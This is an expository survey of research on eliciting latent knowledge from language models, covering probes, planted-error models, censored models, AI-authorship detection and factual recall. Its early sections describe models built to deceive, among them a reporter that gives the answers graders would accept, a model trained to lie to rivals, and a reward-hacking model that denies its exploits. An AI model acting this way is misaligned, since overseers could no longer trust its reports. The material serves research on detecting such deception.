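Researchers can label clips and lists of apples because they know the right counts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered what to do when people cannot check the answer. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people approve or reject the sequence based on the predicted video. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video looks normal. To predict that video, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations.

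Christiano and colleagues imagine eliciting this latent knowledge by adding a second readout, the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, a direct translator, reports what the activations represent. The other, a human simulator, computes what a person would conclude from the video, so it gives wrong answers whenever the video would fool that person. The same ambiguity arose with the bird classifiers when every training image had a matching background.

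Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a theorem about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Suppose the people or programs grading the answers make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training. Training may then produce a system that gives the answers its graders would accept instead of honest answers. If the graders make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally gives the graders' answers. The theorem covers training that depends only on behavior, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback instead.

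An early method of this kind needs no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimizing

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages always giving 0.5, which would add 0.25 to the loss, whereas probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 add only 0.01. The method, contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent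 search did not fall.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth, though, so any property that holds for exactly one of the two versions can minimize it. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method could instead detect whether a character in the prompt agreed with the answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, including some that train on easy questions with the aim of generalizing to hard ones. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when prompted for factual correctness. No method was reliable across their tests.

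### Models trained to be wrong for "Bob"

To compare such methods, researchers need models that give wrong answers to questions whose right answers are known. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 of them by training eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, a model trained on addition problems accepts a sum in the "Bob" case if its first digit is one too high.

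A model trained this way might not still compute the truth when the prompt names Bob, so the researchers checked by training probes with correct labels on both kinds of prompt. On the hardest quarter of the questions, the truth was about as easy to recover from the final layer with Bob's name (an AUROC of 0.862) as with Alice's (0.867). This was a readout failure, because the information was present but the output followed another rule.

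A user who distrusts a model has no correct labels for the cases in which it misleads. Mallen and colleagues therefore also trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and tested them on Bob's. They reported the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on correct answers to Alice's prompts, and the floor is that of a probe trained to predict Bob's mistaken answers. The best method, a labeled probe that used both the "yes" and "no" versions of each question, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% on the same test. Because it needs no labels, it should be possible to train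 it on all the questions, but doing so lowered its recovery to 15%.

Probes at middle layers usually kept tracking the truth on Bob's prompts, while probes at later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong answer. The probes were trained on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer are the same, so the training examples cannot determine which of the two a probe learns.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an extreme case of this. A prompt gave Gemma-2-9B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A final-layer probe trained to find the true bit on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, so it ranked nearly every pair of a 0 and a 1 in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000. Someone with only the first probe might have concluded that the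 model had stopped representing the truth.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. Even that would show the information was still there, but a fact that a model had to infer could be much harder to recover. Jayabahu could not test this because none of the models reliably deceived rivals when they had to infer the bit. Published lie detectors have a similar weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a 2026 evaluation, found that nearly all earlier probes scored below chance on a test that separated truth from compliance with instructions.

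### Why planted failures may be easier

The quirky models show that a probe can recover the truth behind a wrong answer, but researchers planted that wrong answer. Planted behavior may occupy a small part of a model and therefore be easy to detect, as Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Prompt wording can matter too. When Mallen and colleagues trained and tested one model on a mixture of differently worded prompts, the average share of the gap recovered fell from 63% to 41%. Their best method fell only from 87% to 83%, but contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to about zero.

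Casademunt and colleagues studied failures that nobody had planted for an experiment, using Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false statements about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. Several methods produced more true answers, including training on honest answers about unrelated topics and prompting without the usual chat format. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements also did well at detecting false answers. Some of the success with planted failures therefore carries over to these models, although no method eliminated the false answers.

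Censorship still resembles a planted failure in that the models appear to know what they are leaving out. Other errors may not involve such knowledge. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a set of extra weights that switch on after a model has answered and make it review its answer. They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. The reviews were correct about 96% of the time, while the model without the extra weights never admitted anything. But in tests on other models, the reviews were poor at detecting made-up statistics unless the training had included examples. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case there is no hidden knowledge for a review or a probe to recover.

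## Language models asked whether a text was written by an AI

The quirky and censored models gave wrong answers because someone had trained them to. Ordinary post-training can also make a model's answers diverge from the information in its activations. Laubrock studied this by asking models whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The evidence is in the text itself, so the model does not have to recall any facts.

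The study compared six base models, each with 4 to 12 billion weights, to their post-trained versions on three sets of German texts. The first set contained 300 chat messages, each cut to 25 words. Students wrote 61 of them, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest in the style of a private group chat. The second contained 103 segments of newspaper articles, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4. The third contained 119 pairs of textbook summaries, each pair with one by a human and one by ChatGPT.

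### Sensitivity and criterion

For each text, Laubrock computed a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers:

score = log P("AI") − log P("human").

A score above zero means that the model prefers "AI". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perceptual judgments, describes such scores with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of text:

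d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1.35 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83, and a d′ of −1.35 to about 0.17, which means that the AI text gets the higher score in only 17% of pairs. The other number, the criterion, measures the overall preference for one answer.

A bias toward "human" alone lowers every score by the same amount. Suppose an AI text scores +0.5 and a human text −0.5, so the model classifies both correctly. Subtracting 2 from each gives −1.5 and −2.5, and the model answers "human" both times. But the AI text still has the higher score, so d′ is unchanged. Such a bias can cause many wrong answers, but it cannot push d′ below zero. d′ is negative only if human texts tend to score higher than AI texts, which means that whatever distinguishes AI writing moves the score toward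 "human".

In a pilot test, commercial models showed both kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 16% of the AI chat messages as AI under any prompt, but its confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, so a different threshold would correct many of its answers. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, a ranking worse than chance, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

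The criterion and d′ are not perfectly independent in practice. Changing the share of AI-written texts given in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the open-weight models' criterion by 1.19 on average, and their d′ by 0.14.

### Probes and answers before and after post-training

Laubrock trained linear probes on activations at the last position of the prompt. The table gives the range of d′ across models, with the probes' median in brackets.

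| Texts | Probes | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.95 to 1.80 (1.35) | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 1.65 to 3.14 (2.66) | −0.36 to +0.60 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 2.36 to 3.73 (3.70) | −0.12 to +1.64 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

On each set, the worst probe outperformed the best answers. With shuffled labels, the probes performed at chance. The figures for the answers measure how well the models ranked the texts, not how often they were right. In 23 of these 36 combinations of model and text set, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

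Post-training made the ranking worse on average. With the same prompt and texts, d′ was lower after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Individual results depended on the wording of the prompt. The mean change across three wordings was −0.29, but d′ fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

For three of the base models, the developers also released versions from each stage of post-training. Most of the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. On the textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 8B fell from +0.43 to −0.04 at this stage and stayed near zero through the later stages, which used reinforcement learning and preference data.

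On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and low readability as signs of AI writing. In this collection, the students' messages had more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. In four post-trained models, G, the lens model's measure of how well the models' cue weights matched the cues' actual relation to authorship, was between −0.49 and −0.61. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing from texts about earlier chatbots, but did not test this.

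Putting sixteen correctly labeled texts in the prompt reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Part of the failure was therefore that the models associated the wrong cues with AI, which examples could correct. But in all five of Laubrock's comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, the post-trained version still did worse after the examples.

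Post-training also changed how much the stated share of AI texts affected the scores. Raising that share from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 16, so an ideal judge would raise every score by ln 16, or about 2.77. The base models raised them by 6% to 51% of that amount, and five of the six post-trained models by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much. Some of this increase occurred because post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general.

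### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, in which the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The set contained 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, and the highest possible d′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
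| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probes recovered the truth perfectly from all six base models, but four of the models gave poor answers. Post-training fixed the answers of these four, and the probes' scores stayed at or near the maximum. The evidence is weaker for the two Gemma models, because their base versions put only 18% and 25% of their probability on "True" and "False" combined.

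A probe trained on simple statements without "not" suggests what went wrong in the other two. When Laubrock applied it to the negated statements, it ranked them in the wrong order, with a d′ of −1.43 in Apertus and −1.28 in OLMo 2. It apparently detected whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the negation. The base models may have based their answers on the same property, but Laubrock did not check this statement by statement.

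Post-training barely improved OLMo 2's answers on a set of affirmative statements about miscellaneous facts. The base model's answers already had a d′ of 1.79, not far below the probe's 2.15, and post-training raised it only to 1.84. The model seems to have lacked some of the facts, which a better readout cannot supply.

The fine-tuning data may explain why the results on the two tasks went in opposite directions. A search of the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This is only a correlation, and other conversations could have taught the model to handle negation.

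### The readout is more than the last layer

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. It works here because the base and fine-tuned versions started from the same weights. For the authorship of textbook summaries, d′ depended more on which version the lower layers came from than on which version the upper layers came from. If fine-tuning had changed only the readout, d′ would have depended on the source of the upper layers.

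| Apertus, first 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline. For negated statements, the repair depended mainly on layers 9 to 16. As the table shows, a stitched model can do better or worse than both of the models it combines, so stitching shows which weights can produce the difference, but not necessarily where the model computes it.

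Activation patching also showed which positions in the prompt accounted for the difference between the base and fine-tuned models. At layer 16 of Apertus, replacing the base model's activations for the text itself with the fine-tuned model's left d′ at 0.43. Replacing those at the positions after the text, which contain the question and the cue to answer, lowered d′ to −0.42. The reverse replacement at these later positions raised the fine-tuned model's d′ from −0.04 to +0.41. From layer 14 onward, the later positions accounted for the difference in both Apertus and OLMo 2. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations for the text also accounted for part of it.

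For authorship, the "readout" therefore includes how later positions take up information from the text, which begins well before the last layer. Post-training also sometimes damaged this information. In four of the six model families, it made probes at the last position less accurate on at least one set of texts. For Gemma 3 4B on textbook summaries, the drop in the upper layers was 0.90.

The negated statements make the distinction even less clear. Replacing only the Apertus base model's activation at the last position of layer 16 with the fine-tuned model's raised its d′ from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for the 300 pairs in this test. The later layers were still the base model's, so they could produce the right answer from a suitable activation. Yet a linear probe at about layer 21 could recover the truth perfectly from the base model's own activations. The probe result points to a readout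 failure, while the patching result suggests that the earlier layers represented the information in a form that the later layers did not use. A repair could change either the earlier or the later layers. The patch may also have transferred the answer itself rather than a better representation of the statement.

In OLMo 2, fine-tuning improved the answers partly by changing how the model encoded the statement. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations at the statement's positions into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. The figure was 75% when the statement came before the question, so that its encoding could not depend on the question. If the boundary between representation and readout is set at layer 12, this looks largely like a fault in how the base model encoded negation. The same wrong answers count as readout failures if the boundary is set near the output.

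### What 2,000 correct labels changed

To test whether training data can set the direction of the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions also received about 2,000 judgments of German news texts, with correct labels, random labels, or labels for an unrelated question about the topic. The table gives d′ for the answers about authorship.

| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
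|---|---|---|---|---|
| News from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries, although different AI models had written those texts. On chat messages, the same training made the answers worse than chance. The model still had the information, since a probe trained on the chat messages reached a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 before the training. But the cues differ between kinds of text. A probe trained on news in the original base model also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, with a d′ of −0.44.

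After training with the new labels, the model's answers on individual chat messages followed the news probe, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. This suggests that the new labels taught the model to use the cues of AI-written news. In the bird classifiers, too, a readout fitted to one set of examples relied on cues that failed on another. Labels from several kinds of text might prevent this, but the experiment did not test them.

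The training could change weights in every layer, but probes fitted before training worked almost as well afterward at the text's token positions. The experiment does not explain the original decline, since training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it. Those conversations were only about 2% of OLMo 2's official fine-tuning data.

### Does unused information count as represented?

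Laubrock describes authorship as something the models represent but misread. Whether they represent it is open to dispute, because simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did. A classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on chat messages and an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets. A probe on the average input embedding, which a model assigns to the words before its first layer, reached a d′ of 1.48 on chat messages. A probe deep in the network may therefore recover only traces of the wording, which are present in the text itself whether or not the model represents authorship.

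In neuroscience, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call the underlying inference the "decoder's dictum". The dictum is that if a decoder can recover information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false.

Some philosophical accounts of representation also require that the system use the information. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding requires use because researchers cite representations to explain behavior, so saying that a model represents a noun as singular should imply that it would have failed without that representation.

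Harding tests whether a model uses a piece of information by making it harder for every plausible probe to recover, while leaving other properties alone. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing information about grammatical number should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count as evidence, since both are singular.

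This criterion creates a problem for the idea of a readout failure, because a model that must use information in order to represent it cannot represent authorship and ignore it. But a model can also use the information backward. Where d′ is far below zero, the scores clearly depend on something that distinguishes the two kinds of text. Removing that information should bring d′ up toward zero, which is an improvement, so a test that looks only for worse outputs would miss the dependence. Harding recommends testing whether a system uses information on inputs it handles correctly. For errors like these, a measure of reliance, which counts changes in either direction, is more suitable.

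Harding also ties representation to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation should not do this. The difference matters here because a model might use stylistic cues to predict the next word but ignore them when asked about authorship. On a general account, using the cues for prediction could be enough for them to count as represented. Laubrock did not test whether the models use the cues to predict the next word.

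In *What are representations for?* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao separates several meanings of "representation". It can mean a pattern of activity that varies with some property, or something that plays a particular role, such as carrying information for a user. Probe accuracy can establish that such a pattern exists, but not that it plays such a role. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), Cao accepted the looser usage and objected only to switching between the two and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't".

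*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes stricter criteria for belief-like states. Such a state should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in choosing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein treat each criterion as a matter of degree. In their earlier work, the accuracy of some truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Laubrock's authorship probes do badly on uniformity, because the direction that identifies AI-written news has the wrong sign on chat messages. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a direction that flips between subjects as a different code for each subject. At most, then, the models have several sets of cues about authorship rather than one general belief.

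*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points to a long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information. If that view is right, probes are relevant evidence. But information is everywhere. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a rock with a thermometer. Both carry information, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature.

One reply to the objection is to claim only that the information is available, which is all the definition of a readout failure requires. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, similarly separate a neural response's sensitivity to a feature from its downstream effects. The weaker claim about availability is compatible with the word-count result and is often enough for choosing a remedy.

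The stronger claim, that the model represents authorship in a way that explains its behavior, needs evidence that the model uses the representation. Laubrock's training experiment provides some. The trained model's answers on chat messages followed the news probe even after controlling for a classifier based on word frequencies (a partial correlation of 0.63), while that classifier added almost nothing once the probe was included (0.06). So the model had learned to use something closer to the base model's activations than to simple word counts. These are still correlations, and steering did not establish whether the representation explains the answers. In 6 of 17 authorship tests, adding the "AI" direction moved the answer toward "human" more than nearly all control directions did. But Laubrock points out that a model whose answers are already reversed should respond this way, so the result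 is not independent evidence.

The word-count objection is much weaker for negated statements. Whether "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true depends on where Bokaro is. The sentence doesn't include that fact, so the model has to get it from its weights and combine it with the negation. A probe that recovers the answer on new statements therefore detects more than the wording.

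## Hallucination about facts the model has stored

A language model that gives the wrong location for the city of Bokaro may never have stored the right one, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these two cases apart in 13 models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each.

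The study used only the models' answers because the developers of the strongest models do not release the weights. This limits what it can show about readout failures, because a stored fact that never reaches the activations counts as a representation failure, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the fact reached the activations.

### When a model encodes a fact and when it knows it

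Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In a text that mentions Oasis first, the band is the subject of the fact and the club is the object. The answer to a direct question is the object ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"), and the answer to a reverse question is the subject ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

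Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. The study then uses two definitions:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia text leading up to the object. One task is to continue the text, and the other is to answer a question about the object.
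- A model knows a fact if it passes all four questions that come without this text. Two are direct and two are reverse, with two wordings for each direction.

The remaining four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse ones.

In this study, thinking means generating intermediate text before the final answer. Calderon and colleagues tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not work out the object step by step from other facts. They tested knowledge both with and without thinking.

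### Five knowledge profiles

Together, these tests give each fact one of five profiles. Suppose a model can name the Boardwalk after reading the passage about Oasis. If it also passes all four questions without thinking, the profile is direct recall. If it passes them all only with thinking, the profile is recall with thinking. If it fails at least one question both with and without thinking, the profile is a recall failure.

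Suppose the model cannot name the club even when given the passage. If it also fails the questions, with and without thinking, the profile is an encoding failure. If it passes them with thinking, the profile is inference without encoding. The model might have reasoned that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models.

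| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
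| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, the strongest in the study, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall roughly 25% to 33% of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but could not recall without it.

In Google's Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% of all facts in the 1B version to 23% in the 27B version. The larger model also seems to have been better at accessing the facts it stored. Without thinking, it could produce 47% of the facts it encoded, compared with 6% for the 1B model. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models store more but do not necessarily get better at accessing it. Among the facts that the model could not produce even with thinking, the share that were recall failures rose from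 13% in the 1B version to 58% in the 27B version, because the larger model had many more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking helped more with rare facts and narrowed that gap to 12.5 points.

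A lack of storage capacity no longer explains the strongest models' errors on these facts well, though earlier researchers usually gave it as the reason for errors about rare facts. The explanation still fits smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B, where the encoding gap between rare and popular facts was much larger.

### Reversed questions

Language models also have trouble recalling a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the models were then given the description, the correct name was no more likely than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

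The effect was much milder in WikiProfile. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. One likely reason the effect was milder is that real facts appear in many texts, some of which mention the two entities in the opposite order.

On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the direct one, and for nine of the 13 models it was easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But a multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options, so a model that has learned only the direct association could start from "Oasis", retrieve the Boardwalk, and match it to the question. Thinking might work similarly, by generating candidate bands and checking each one.

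Other evidence suggests that the reverse association can be missing. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training objectives on four reversal benchmarks. Models learned to answer reversed questions only if training required them to predict the entity that normally comes first. Probes and distances between activations suggested that these models stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact. If so, a model that has seen a fact in only one order has an encoding failure for the other.

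The remedies that work fit this explanation. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues produced the second order automatically by reversing the training text while keeping chosen parts, such as names, intact. The training objective also matters. On one reversed task in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a Llama model trained to predict the next word scored 0%, while GLM, which learned by filling in blanks, scored about 80%. Changing Llama's fine-tuning objective raised its score by about 70 points.

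### How much the definitions contribute

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. This difference in criteria alone can create an apparent recall problem. A model that passed each task independently with probability 0.9, whether or not the task supplied the Wikipedia text, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. It would have no particular difficulty with recall, yet its figures would be similar to GPT-5's without thinking, which are 95% and 62%. Real results on related questions are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

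A fairer comparison leaves out the reverse questions, because the two encoding tasks, like the direct questions, require the object as the answer. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it encoded, and both direct questions for 82.9%, so the shortfall drops from about 35% to 17%. Part of the reported recall problem is therefore a problem with reversal, which may be better explained by a missing association. The remaining 17% is still a substantial gap between what the model produces with and without the passage.

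The passage might also help a model guess, since it is about 100 words long and can reveal the period, the place and the kind of answer required. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting only objects that a language model judged hard to guess. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the passages do not simply give the answers away. But stronger models are also better at guessing. Testing the models on events that happened after their training would show how much they can guess.

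Calderon and colleagues point out that thinking recovered far more of the encoded facts than of the others, of which it recovered less than 20%. This difference would appear if thinking retrieves stored facts, but also if some facts are easier to guess, both from the passage and by thinking.

Finally, developers probably emphasize Wikipedia in their training data, so 95% to 98% is likely close to the best case. Gemini 2.5 Flash encoded 91% of the facts in WikiProfile. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, without thinking, answered only 20.6% of questions correctly on SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions. Some of those errors may be recall failures too, but the Wikipedia results do not show how many.

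### Answers that a probe ranks first and the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts in the activations of three models with 8 to 9 billion weights or slightly fewer. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was not among them. They then measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct one got the higher score:

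K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs).

K depends on how one scores the answers. Three of the four scores used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model judged the answer. The fourth came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. In this framework, a model has hidden knowledge if K is higher for a score based on its activations than for any score based on its outputs.

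One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. It gave the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", probabilities of 0.012 and almost zero. Pairing each correct answer with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The output probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the "True" score in five, and the probe in all eight.

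The probe outperformed every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A preference for answers the model is likely to give cannot explain this result. The correct answers in the probe's training data were ones the model gave by default, so such a preference would have counted against answers it never gave.

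Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. Much of the hidden knowledge is therefore of little use to a method that can only choose among answers the model generates.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a similar gap when sampling 30 answers per question. In some groups of questions where Mistral-7B-Instruct showed no preference for the correct answer, using a probe to choose among the answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. On general-knowledge questions, the probe detected errors better at the words that state the answer (AUROC 0.85) than at the end of the response (0.71).

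Orgad and colleagues also divided errors into types and trained probes to recognize them. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which a model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer. An error detector may therefore respond largely to uncertainty, and a model can be uncertain without storing the right answer. When transferred to tasks that required different skills, the probes rarely did better than the model's output probabilities.

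Ranking several answers to the same question, as *Inside-Out* does, is better evidence of knowledge than detecting individual errors. But in both studies the probe used activations the model computed with a candidate answer already in its input. The results therefore show that those activations can distinguish the right answer from wrong ones, but not that the right answer was in the activations at the end of the question, where the model had to start answering.

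### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined the activations at that position. They asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, 500 questions and counted a failure whenever the first token of the correct answer was not the model's top choice. They call a failure readable if, in the middle layers, this token scores higher than up to eight decoys (answers to other questions of the same kind).

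Depending on the model, 23% to 42% of the failures were readable with the logit lens, 33% to 43% with a version of the lens corrected for each layer, and 27% to 31% with a trained probe. Only 10% to 16% were readable with all three methods. A control probe trained on random labels found 10% to 15% readable, about the rate expected from guessing among nine options.

This is evidence that some factual errors are readout failures. A probe that picked out the right answer from all possible ones would be stronger evidence, because that is harder than picking it out from eight decoys. Each method found no sign of the answer in more than half of the failures. Those may be representation failures, although another probe might still detect the answer.

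To explain why a readable answer can lose, Ruscio and Thompson looked at the last step of the readout. The output layer holds a list of weights W_v for each token v. It multiplies these by the final activation h and adds up the results to get the token's score, or logit:

z_v = h·W_v.

The selection margin is the difference between the logit of the correct token a and that of its strongest competitor b:

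M = z_a − z_b.

The model chooses the correct token if M is positive. A token can therefore have considerable support in the activations and still not be chosen, because another token has slightly more.

Splitting h into its average over all questions, h̄, and the deviation for the current question, Δh, divides the margin into two parts:

M = (h̄·W_a − h̄·W_b) + (Δh·W_a − Δh·W_b).

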